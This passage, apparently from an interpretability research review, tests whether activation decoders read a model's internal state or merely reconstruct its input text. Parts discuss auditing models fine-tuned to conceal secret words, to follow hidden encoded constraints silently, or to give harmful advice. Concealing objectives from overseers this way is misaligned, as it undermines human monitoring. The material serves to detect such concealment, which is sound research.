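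The text baseline is easier to beat than it looks. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike without knowing that there are workers in the building, but the platoon leader who passes on the order does know. The baseline receives only the story, so it must give the same answer for both men about whether they could foresee the harm. The probe reads an activation from a prompt that names the person in question, so its answers can differ.

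The probe has a further advantage because Yu and colleagues take the activation after the model has written out its reasoning. By then the model may already have written that the general didn't know about the workers, and the probe could then be detecting a conclusion already stated in the text. A fairer baseline would receive the story, the question and the model's written reasoning.

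## Could the decoder be answering from the input text?

A decoder that works by text inversion passes the shuffled-example and null controls, because it needs the activation to recover the text. Suppose it recovers every name in the earlier set of 100 athletes from five sports and can already match each name to a sport. It would score 100% with the right activations and about 41% with activations swapped between athletes.

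The decoder's output depends entirely on the example, but anyone who had read the names could have given the same answers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* calls text inversion the usual objection to methods that put activations into words. Testing for text inversion means measuring how well a reader could answer from the text and how much of the text the activations contain.

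### Giving the same model the text

Li and colleagues ran this test on six sets of questions from earlier papers on verbalizers. Each question asks for a fact about something named in the input text, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target model and the verbalizer were copies of the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. The text-only baseline was the same model given no activations. An output counted as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

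The table gives accuracy in percent. LIT is Latent Interpretation Tuning, the verbalizer that Pan and colleagues trained on questions and answers. The LIT and Patchscopes figures are averages over activations from layers 1 to 15.

| Question set | Examples | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
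| Countries and currencies | 128 | 79 | 31 | 82 | 77 | 14 | 85 |
| Foods and countries | 36 | 45 | 21 | 58 | 48 | 1 | 45 |
| Athletes' positions | 1,344 | 66 | 41 | 59 | 59 | 22 | 57 |
| Athletes' sports | 1,088 | 84 | 73 | 76 | 78 | 61 | 83 |
| Products and companies | 864 | 67 | 32 | 67 | 67 | 47 | 68 |
| Stars and constellations | 176 | 41 | 28 | 43 | 39 | 15 | 67 |
| Average | | 64 | 38 | 64 | 61 | 27 | 68 |

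On average, LIT ties with the text baseline for Llama and scores below it for Ministral. Patchscopes scores far below the baseline for both models, even though it gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer. Li and colleagues conclude that these questions don't require privileged information.

The tie for Llama depends on how the six sets are averaged. The published average gives 36 questions about food as much weight as 1,344 about athletes' positions. If every question counts equally, LIT leads the text baseline by about 71% to 66% for Llama and trails it by about 66% to 69% for Ministral. LIT's lead on both athlete sets for Llama is statistically significant, so it beat the text baseline at naming an athlete's sport, though the text baseline scores higher on that set with Ministral.

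The Patchscopes figures changed when Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the runs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors. The average rose from 38% to 49%, and the score for athletes' sports from 73% to 86%. The new average is still well below 64%, but the new athlete score is above the text baseline's 76%.

### Answering from rebuilt text

The text-only baseline shows that the text is enough to answer many of these questions, but not that a verbalizer could recover that text from the activations. Li and colleagues tested separately whether it could.

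1. They trained a model, the inverter, to rebuild passages from Llama's layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a collection of web text.
2. They ran Llama on the benchmark's input texts and collected its activations at layer 15.
3. The inverter turned those activations back into text.
4. Another copy of Llama received the rebuilt text and the question, with no activations, and answered.

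Given the activations from every token, the inverter recovered the text almost word for word, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the original) of 95 out of 100. Given only the last token's activation, an inverter using the small model T5-Base scored 13, and one based on Llama scored 6.

The single-activation errors often keep the kind of sentence but change the names. Given the activation for a phrase about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005, T5-Base wrote about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005.

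The next table compares the answers from rebuilt text with the verbalizers' answers, in percent. The single-activation column uses text from T5-Base.

| Question set | LIT, layer 15 | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes, usual scoring | Patchscopes, layer 15, one attempt | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries and currencies | 78 | 82 | 31 | 11 | 44 |
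| Foods and countries | 30 | 59 | 21 | 9 | 25 |
| Athletes' positions | 68 | 58 | 41 | 8 | 21 |
| Athletes' sports | 83 | 76 | 73 | 16 | 49 |
| Products and companies | 66 | 68 | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| Stars and constellations | 42 | 42 | 28 | 6 | 5 |

The text rebuilt from all activations is almost identical to the original text, so it gives nearly the same scores. This shows that a verbalizer with access to every activation could do well by inversion. Li and colleagues write that inversion always beats verbalization when both use layer 15, but in their figures LIT scores higher than inversion on both athlete sets.

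They suggest that the scoring rule puts text readers at a disadvantage, because a wordy answer may not reach the right word within 20 tokens. This could explain LIT's lead, but another of their results gives that explanation little support. They trained a second reader on the same questions and answers as LIT, with text in place of activations, so it should have learned to answer as briefly as LIT. Given the text rebuilt from all activations, this reader named the right sport 39% of the time, compared with 76% for the untrained reader, and it did worse than the untrained reader on five of the six sets.

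The single-activation results are harder to interpret. Rebuilt text beats Patchscopes on five of the six sets when both get one attempt at layer 15, and on three when Patchscopes gets its usual many attempts. But the rebuilt text often has the wrong names, and a reader can still answer correctly if the wrong name shares the property being asked about. For instance, Pizza Hut Park and the Emirates Stadium are both football (soccer) grounds, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the sport. Here the activation may have carried information about the sport rather than the exact words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilt text could carry information about the model's internal state, but consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the exact input.

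Copying is easier to detect when a verbalizer writes long descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* counted how many tokens in a row each description shared with the input text (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). The average was 2.8 tokens for a natural language autoencoder that read one activation and 11.2 for one that read twelve consecutive activations.

NLA training can reward copying the input text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a model to rebuild activations from the last twelve tokens of the text instead of a description, and it accounted for 64% of the variation in the activations. The NLA that read twelve activations accounted for about 80%, so quoting the recent text could earn much of the reward. They don't consider this a major problem yet, because the twelve-activation NLA did about as well on their tests as the ordinary NLA. Counting shared tokens misses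 any text that an NLA paraphrases.

### What a tie with the text baseline means

Li and colleagues' verbalizers never saw the input text, so any information they had about a particular example had to come from the activations. A verbalizer that ties with the text baseline may have reconstructed the input text from the activations and answered from that (text inversion), or it may have read out an answer the target model had already computed, such as an athlete's sport. A benchmark of well-known facts gives the same score in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A tie doesn't show that the decoder ignores activations, since it uses them either way.

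Bauer and colleagues point out that when the text reader is a copy of the target model, it can compute the same activations by reading the same text. If the target model represents "basketball" after reading LeBron James's name, so does the copy, and it can use that information in its answer. One would therefore expect a tie even if the verbalizer reads facts the target model has worked out.

If the target model is fixed, the input text determines its activations, so by the data-processing inequality no decoder can beat every possible text reader. A decoder that beats a text baseline has only beaten a particular reader with a particular amount of text, training and computing time.

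Li and colleagues propose a better test, using inputs for which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers. Suppose the target model answers "tennis" when asked which sport an obscure athlete plays, while the verbalizer, given the athlete's name in plain text, answers "golf". If the verbalizer switches to "tennis" when it receives the target model's activations, its new answer probably comes from those activations. The researcher should score the verbalizer against the target model's answer, even if that answer is false.

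### Why did the model change its mind?

The MATS researchers looked for questions that nearby text doesn't answer, such as why a model reasoning step by step backtracks, or abandons its current approach. They collected 2,000 pieces of reasoning about arithmetic problems from Qwen3-32B, used a judge to find where the model backtracked, and kept the cases where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. An activation oracle then received activations from only a few tokens, such as "-4006." or a full stop followed by "Wait", and had to explain what was wrong.

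About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then gave a language model the preceding text, without activations, and removed the cases it could answer. That left about 5% of all answers, or roughly 100 of the 2,300 places where the model backtracked.

The 5% is an indirect estimate of how often the oracle read something beyond the text. It could be too low, because the oracle may have used the model's internal state in some of the cases that the text reader also solved. It could be too high, because a better text reader might have solved more cases, and because if the oracle often attributes backtracking to a common mistake, such as a wrong sign, it will sometimes be right by luck. Scoring each explanation against a different place where the model backtracked would show how much of the 5% is luck.

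The researchers also ran two text baselines. In the first, a language model saw only the tokens the oracle's activations came from, and it got 0 of 181 cases right. In the second, it also saw the user's original problem and got 51 right, or 28% if the total was again 181. A text baseline's score therefore depends heavily on which text the model sees.

The researchers concluded that the oracle beat both baselines. This can't be true of a random sample, because the oracle was right only about 10% of the time overall. The 181 cases were therefore probably ones the oracle had already answered correctly. No baseline can beat the oracle on such a set, because it leaves out every case where the text reader is right and the oracle is wrong. A fair comparison would test the oracle and the text reader on all 2,300 cases or a random sample.

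Bauer and colleagues reply that the oracle needs activations from more tokens. On a backtracking task with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last activation. With the last 50 activations, the average was 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when given the full text and asked the same question. The oracle matched that text baseline with about 20 activations.

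This is better evidence for the oracle, because the baseline had all the text that the oracle might have recovered. Still, 2.10 out of 5 is a low score, and the oracle had extensive training in answering questions while the baseline had none. Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same objective with text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. This was a single early run, and they don't treat it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they write, oracles would still be useful for finding what a particular activation contains, but would be no better than text for monitoring a model.

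### Other comparisons with text

The MATS researchers' oracle also beat text readers on three easier tasks. On one, the 15-question multiple-choice test about why the model had backtracked, the oracle scored 66% and the language model that saw only a text fragment scored 47%, a difference of three answers.

The oracle was also better at predicting neighbouring tokens in a piece of reasoning. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and incorrect tokens, was about 38% for the next tokens and 45% for the previous ones. A language model given only the tokens at the activations' positions scored 29.8% and 19.5%, respectively. But recovering the previous tokens is text inversion. The oracle scored higher because its activations carried text that the baseline didn't have, so the result doesn't show whether it can read more than text.

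Steering gave a result that text inversion can't easily explain. The researchers added a vector for the concept of a pirate to the target model's activations, at increasing strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the target model's output was almost unchanged and a language model that read it found nothing unusual, but the oracle detected a change. The experiment used one concept, with five questions at each strength, so it shows that the oracle can detect such a change but not how reliably.

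On the three prompts about topics that the Chinese government censors, reading the text worked at least as well as reading the activations. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation usually matched the oracle. On the prompts about Falun Gong and Xinjiang, the copy gave more detail than the oracle about what the target model was withholding.

### A stronger reader of the same text

Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which descriptions of a model's activations helped the model more than the text did. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at four to eight places in the text. The descriptions led to more accurate answers for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question.

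Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The text therefore contained the information, but Qwen3-8B couldn't report it when asked. Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. If the aim is to learn what Qwen3-8B represents but can't report, Qwen3-8B is the right text baseline. Someone who only wants to know the author's native language would do better to give the essay to Opus.

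Qwen3-8B's activations may not be the only source of the improvement. Before its main training, the NLA learned from descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after reading the text that preceded each activation. The NLA may have learned from Sonnet how to infer things about authors from their writing, then applied that skill to text it recovered from the activations. Qwen3-8B also received eight descriptions of each activation, which gave it more to work with than a single reading of the text. A useful control would train Qwen3-8B to produce Sonnet's descriptions from the text, then have it answer from its own descriptions.

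Bauer and colleagues tried to prevent text inversion by changing the training questions. They had Sonnet 4.6 divide a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The oracle would see activations only from the first part, and they told Sonnet to choose questions that were hard to answer from that part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with these raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310. Sonnet's instructions don't guarantee that the text is insufficient, so each question still needs a text-only test. Bauer and colleagues recommend checking explicitly that an evaluation is hard for a model that sees only text.

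### The activation bottleneck

Activation oracles have to answer without seeing the target model's input, although the researcher nearly always has it. Karvonen and colleagues defend this restriction as a deliberate way to make training tasks harder. A model learns nothing from repeating a passage that is in its prompt, but it has to learn to read activations if they are all it has. This is why text inversion is one of the oracle's training tasks.

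Karvonen also worries that an oracle with access to the text would learn a shortcut. If asked which words a model would write after "She walked to", it could continue the sentence itself and ignore the activations. He hadn't tested whether this happens. One of his co-authors calls the bottleneck a bit of a trick and isn't sure how much more researchers can gain from it.

This is a good reason to withhold the text during training, but testing still needs a text baseline, because an oracle can learn to read activations and still report only what is in the text. A user who has the text also needs to know whether the oracle adds anything to it, and separate scores for the oracle and a text reader can't show that. Suppose each answers 64 of 100 questions correctly. They might be right on the same 64, or they might have only 28 in common, in which case the oracle correctly answers 36 questions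 that the text reader misses.

A more useful experiment gives one reader the text and another reader both the text and the decoder's output. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used this design to test whether three activation-based tools, including NLAs, help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. For two target models, none of the tools improved on a predictor that saw only the transcript. Neither manual prompt changes nor an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings made any difference. The tools also didn't help with a third target, a reasoning model.

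The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the concept in the edit and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, a judge found in the NLA's output an explicit statement that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. The predictor usually had to guess that the two were causally linked because they appeared near each other, and it could often do that from the transcript too. The same kinds of tools did help with a different task, working out what a model had learned from narrow fine-tuning.

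### Activation differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can give a model information that isn't in its input text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do. It used 33 fine-tuned models, including ones that had learned false facts, gave bad advice or concealed a secret word.

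Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averages the difference:

*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ from the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ from the original model), for token *j*.

Both models read the same text, so the subtraction cancels much of what the text contributes. The text is also unrelated to the fine-tuning, so even recovering the text perfectly wouldn't reveal the objective.

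The researchers decoded *δ*ⱼ with Patchscopes and the logit lens. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers to 20 ordinary prompts changed. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscopes returned tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

An agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to describe the fine-tuning objective, and could also send a few prompts of its own to both models. Other agents saw the models' normal answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the activation differences, and could send up to 50 more prompts. A judge that knew the true objective graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required details.

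| Information | Extra prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent given activation differences used one-tenth as many extra prompts as the best prompting-only agent and identified the broad objective more than twice as often. It succeeded even with no extra prompts, including on the model with a preference for cats. The prompting-only agents did very well on the models with secret words, whose responses openly showed that they had learned a guessing game. Better prompts might have uncovered more of the other objectives. Still, the activation differences gave the agent information that the others didn't get from the models' output.

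The advantage depends on how narrow the fine-tuning is. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. When they mixed the fine-tuning data for false facts with an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. They suspect the traces come from overfitting, because a model that sees only documents about cake can improve its predictions by always representing cake. The method's success rate would probably be lower than 91% on a model with more varied training.

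## Does the answer change when the model's state changes but the text does not?

A decoder that works only by text inversion must give the same answer whenever the text is the same. To test for this, researchers keep the text fixed, change something about the target model, such as its weights, and check whether the decoder's answer changes to match.

Suppose researchers fine-tune three copies of one model on facts about an invented athlete called Dana Orrell. One copy learns that she plays basketball, another tennis and the third golf. Each copy then reads "My name is Dana Orrell", and a decoder names her sport from the activations. An answer based on the sentence alone must be the same for all three copies, so it can be right for only one.

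More generally, suppose *m* versions of a target model read the same text, and let *t*ₖ be the right answer for version *k*. If all the answers differ and an output can match only one of them, a decoder that uses only the text gives the same output *c* every time and scores

*M* = (1/*m*) Σₖ *s*(*c*, *t*ₖ) ≤ 1/*m*.

A text-only decoder can score at most 33% with three versions and 5% with twenty. Swapping activations between the versions is a shuffled-example control within a single text. The swap doesn't change that decoder's score, but it lowers the score of a decoder that reads the model's state.

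### What researchers can change

Fine-tuning gives the cleanest test because every word of the input can stay the same.

Researchers can also place the same few words after two different passages and decode only the activations at those words. If the decoder's answer changes, it isn't relying on those words alone. This doesn't rule out text inversion, because the activations also carry information about the earlier passage, and the decoder could be recovering that passage's text.

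A third option is to add a steering vector *v* to the target model's activations, changing *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Because the researcher knows what was added, steering is a good way to check that a decoder can detect any change at all. But a vector for a familiar concept may be much easier to decode than anything the model computes without steering.

An answer that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The target model may not represent the difference at the layer and position in question. One way to check is to train a probe to tell the two states apart. The decoder's probabilities may also have shifted without changing its top answer, as with default answers.

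### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset with three versions, around facts that only the target model has learned. They invented people and gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They then fine-tuned target models on biographies and interviews containing these facts, but did not train the verbalizers on them.

- In the original PersonaQA, the facts fit the names, so a reader could guess some of them from the kind of name.
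- PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the facts among the people, which removes this connection.
- PersonaQA-Fantasy uses made-up people with made-up attributes.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Facts | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| Original | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
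| Original | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

On PersonaQA-Fantasy, all three methods scored zero on every attribute.

LIT named the right country for 72% of questions before the shuffle and 3% after it. Its average over the six attributes fell from 33% to 3.5%. Most of its original score therefore seems to have come from the fit between names and facts, which the text-only baseline could also partly use.

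Patchscopes still scored 24% on sports and 27% on board games after the shuffle. Li and colleagues think this is more likely to be luck than a sign that Patchscopes was reading the target model's new knowledge. There are few common sports and board games, and Patchscopes gets one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer, so guessing that many times might score as well.

The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are weaker evidence than they appear, because a verbalizer can score there only by producing an invented word it has never seen. It might fail to do so even if it could read the target model's state. The answers in PersonaQA-Shuffled are ordinary words, so the low scores there are more informative.

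Li and colleagues also gave activations from the model trained on shuffled facts to the verbalizer, then compared its answers with both the shuffled facts and the original ones. The answers fit the original facts better. For example, suppose a woman with a Brazilian-sounding name comes from Brazil in the original version and from Norway after the shuffle. The target model learned "Norway" in fine-tuning, but the verbalizer is more likely to answer "Brazil".

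Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer was answering from its own knowledge. But it might have been reading an older association in the target model, which, like the verbalizer, began as a copy of Llama and had probably learned to connect such names with Brazil before the fine-tuning. Either way, the verbalizer's answers didn't reflect what the target model learned from fine-tuning.

### When the verbalizer knows the answers

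Perhaps a verbalizer can read a fact only if it has the words to express it. Li and colleagues tested this by training the verbalizer on made-up facts as well. They used a larger version of PersonaQA-Fantasy with 200 people and at most ten values for each attribute. They then tested the reverse case, in which only the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target model was an ordinary Llama. These are the average scores over the six attributes.

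| Trained on the made-up facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target model and verbalizer | 35% | 24% |
| Verbalizer only | 37% | 27% |

The verbalizers did no better when the target model had been trained on the facts than when it hadn't. In the reverse case, the target model had never been trained on the made-up labels, so the verbalizers must have supplied them from their own training. They probably recovered the person's name from the activations and then produced the labels paired with that name in their training data. An auditor who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the target model had learned these facts.

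The comparison is rough because the first row covers people held out for testing and the second covers names the verbalizer had learned. Guessing may contribute to both rows. With ten possible values, always giving the most common one scores at least 10%, and Patchscopes gets many attempts. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should score zero in the reverse case, but a verbalizer that had merely learned the list of labels would sometimes be right by luck. Scoring each answer against a different person's facts would show how often that happens.

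Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the target model's activations, and it averaged only 25%, so the activations may have contained little information that a verbalizer could read. But they trained the probe on just 160 people and tested it on 40, and a probe with more data might have found more.

### Same words, different context

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a test that changes the earlier context. The MATS researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area. Qwen3-32B reasoned about both versions. The researchers then picked 54 fragments of its reasoning that don't reveal whether the problem was complete, such as "That means we only need to".

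They gave an activation oracle the activations at these fragments and asked it whether the model was missing information. In one condition, they copied the fragment from the complete problem into the model's reasoning about the incomplete one, so the words at the decoded positions were identical.

| Problem | Source of the decoded words | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 59% |
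| Incomplete | Reasoning about the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning about the complete problem | 57% |

When the decoded words were identical, the oracle gave the same classification for the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. When the problem stayed incomplete but the words changed, the rate changed by 21 percentage points. The oracle's answer depended much more on the words than on whether the model had the information it needed. The oracle never correctly identified what was missing, and any missing information it reported for a complete problem was made up.

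This is a clear failure, but its cause is uncertain. The target model might not represent the missing information while it processes a phrase as bland as "No, because it's a". A probe trained to separate the two conditions could show whether those activations contained the difference. The oracle's probability of answering "yes" might also have risen for incomplete problems without changing the classification, as happened with the oracles that almost always answered "no" to questions about sycophancy.

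The MATS researchers also edited the target model's reasoning in cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack. They introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning and left the decoded words, such as ". Wait,", unchanged. Many edits stopped the model from backtracking or made it backtrack for an unrelated reason. The researchers report results for 15 edited pieces of reasoning.

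| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Stayed the same | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

In one case, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. After the researchers changed the reasoning to check only the last digit, the oracle's answer was that the model was unsure about the result "beyond the last digit". This describes the new reasoning well, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the decoded tokens. In all eight successful cases, the oracle's answer repeated a keyword from the text just before those tokens.

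The oracle's answer changed in 10 of the 15 cases, so it was using more than the decoded words. But the edits changed both the text and the model's reason for backtracking, and the oracle could have produced its eight correct answers just by recovering the nearby text. Repeating a keyword doesn't prove that the oracle used text inversion either, because a correct explanation would often need the same word. A better edit would change only the reason and keep the nearby keywords.

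The answer often changed here but almost never did in the missing-information test, perhaps because the edited text came shortly before the decoded words. The missing information was further back, in the original problem, with the model's own reasoning in between.

### The same test in AObench

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends that future evaluations include tasks on which text inversion can't help. Bauer and colleagues tried to build such tasks into AObench, a suite of eleven tests for activation oracles. One of them, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from the same words preceded by different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully.

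They report that their changes to the oracle's training significantly improved its performance on this test. Its chance-adjusted score for giving specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so even the improved oracle was often vague.

Bauer and colleagues call "Not Just Reading Tokens" a relatively clean test of whether an oracle uses information specific to the activation. It does test this, but it can't show that the information goes beyond the text, because the earlier contexts contain different words. The test also rewards different answers whether or not they are correct. An oracle that samples its answers at random could give two different answers for the same activation, so researchers should also run each activation twice and measure how often the answers differ.

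They also tried rewarding oracles during training for changing their answers when the context changed, and for other qualities such as specificity. Performance improved on some tests and got worse on others. The mixed results may be due to their trouble getting a judge to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Adding a vector

The pirate experiment changed the target model's state more directly. The oracle detected the steering at a strength of 0.15, when a language model reading the output did not detect it. By a strength of 0.5, the steering was obvious in the output.

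This rules out one explanation for the oracle's failures in the other tests, namely that it can't detect a change in the model's state unless the text changes too. However, the text at 0.15 was only nearly identical to the unsteered text. A stricter test would feed the unsteered text to the steered model, so that every word matched.

### Secrets in the weights

Karvonen and colleagues got better results with models that had learned secrets through fine-tuning. They trained their oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to the fine-tuned copies without further training.

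One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The copies read prompts meant to get them to reveal the word, and the oracle had to name it from their activations. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. If all 20 copies read the same prompts, a decoder that used only the text could score at most 5%, so the result is good evidence that the oracle read something that fine-tuning had put into the model.

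In another test, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B received hidden constraints on its answers, written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The model followed the constraints without mentioning them. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence of access to the model's state, because the constraints are in the prompt and an oracle could in principle recover the encoded text and decode it.

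Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracles with methods that use only the target model's text. The best of these had the model continue a user's message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of three tasks but did worse on the third, where the secret was the user's gender. If simple prompting reveals a secret as well as an oracle does, the secret isn't privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, even if the oracle reads it from the activations.

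In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activation differences like those the Activation Difference Lens uses. The test used six models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. The lens did about as well, but its steering strength had to be tuned for the task.

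They also made their own version of PersonaQA with shuffled facts because the original wasn't public. It had 500 biographies and interviews about each of 100 invented people. The fine-tuned models read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the oracle answered questions about that person. Accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained verbalizer to about 14% with the fully trained oracle for the open-weight models, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

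These scores are low, but they are higher than LIT's 3.5% average on Li and colleagues' shuffled version. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so a constant guess would usually score about 5%, as the untrained verbalizer did. The names give no clue to the facts, so the extra nine points probably came from what the target models had learned. One could test this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different shuffles, giving both the same names, and checking whether the oracle's answers fit each copy's own facts better than the other copy's.

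### One text and three models

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* made this kind of comparison with secret words. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four models to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They used NLAs trained on the original models to describe the copies' activations at every position in a conversation.

Four prompts asked for the secret, and none contained any of the three secret words. The three copies of a model read the same prompt but wrote different replies, so the researchers also reported separate results for the text that all three shared. The table shows how often a description contained the copy's own word or either of the other two.

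| Target model | Own word, whole conversation | Own word, shared text | Another copy's word, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion can't produce this pattern, because on average it would name each copy's own word no more often than any one of the other words. The low rate for the other words also shows that the NLAs didn't score hits by mentioning all three words.

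At one position in a prompt asking for the secret word, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described the activation from the "moon" copy as educational material about the moon, the one from the "ship" copy as a list of word associations for "ship", and the one from the "snow" copy as vocabulary about snow, ice and weather. The word is easy to see in these descriptions, but it appears as the topic of a quiz, not as something the model is hiding. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to notice that the same subject kept coming up in text that had nothing to do with it.

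The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval for the copy's own word was 17.0% to 22.7%. They used only three words, so the result may depend on which ones they chose. In Llama-3.3-70B, for example, the NLA named "snow" at 16.6% of positions and "ship" at 10.0%.

### Why do the results differ?

Differences in training data explain some of the difference between the studies. Karvonen and colleagues compared two oracles, each trained on 400,000 examples. One was trained on classification tasks and questions about system prompts, while 60% of the other's examples involved predicting nearby tokens. The more varied training gave better results on most tests, and increasing it to a million examples improved them further.

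Training on token prediction makes text inversion a concern, but the oracles apparently also learned from it to read information that wasn't in the text. For Claude Haiku 3.5, though, all the training mixtures gave about the same accuracy on PersonaQA, so training data can't explain every difference. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have stored the new facts differently. They also trained its oracle somewhat differently.

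Bauer and colleagues found that reading Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 22 instead of layer 18 raised the AObench score by 0.025, and that reading five neighbouring layers together raised it further. Using several layers helped most on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with the original.

The number of activations has a less consistent effect. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles made up fewer details when given activations from more positions, but Karvonen and colleagues got better results on secret words from a single activation than from the whole sequence. A secret that affects every position may be readable from any one of them, while the reason for a change of approach may be spread over many tokens.

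The tests also differ in how many activations the oracle can use. In the missing-information test, it could receive activations from only the few tokens that were identical in both conditions, because the wording of the others would have revealed the context. When fine-tuning changes the model, the whole input can stay the same, so the oracle can use activations from all of it. The oracle's failure on the short fragments may therefore be partly due to the design of the test.

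The kind of information probably matters most. A model trained to hint at "moon" has one secret, relevant to almost everything in its fine-tuning. Training may have pushed all its activations towards that word, much as a steering vector would. The MATS researchers suggest this may be why the original oracles did so well on models with secrets. If so, success with secret words doesn't show that an oracle can read something a model computes only in a particular situation, such as the reason it doubts a calculation.

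PersonaQA involves hundreds of facts, each relevant to only one person. A model can process "My name is Maria Silva" without retrieving her favourite food. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered over 80% of direct questions about the facts correctly, but scored close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The facts may therefore have been available only in response to certain kinds of question.

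Researchers could test this by decoding activations from the end of "What is Maria Silva's favourite food?", just before the target model answers. The food still isn't in the text, but the model must now recall it to answer correctly. If an oracle named the food there but not on "My name is Maria Silva", it probably failed on the name because the model had not yet recalled the fact. If the oracle failed in both places while a probe succeeded at the end of the question, the oracle would be missing information that the activations contain.

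## Does it help if a description picks out its own activation?

NLA descriptions are harder to grade than an answer such as "basketball", because nobody has a correct description of the activation to compare them with. Researchers can test whether each description picks out the activation it came from. If it does, the description almost certainly depends on that activation, but it may still be false. NLAs pass this test almost perfectly, yet most claims in their descriptions have no support in the text the target model was reading.

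### How an NLA learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and outputs a vector *ĥ*. Both vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between them is

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² = 2 − 2 cos(*h*, *ĥ*).

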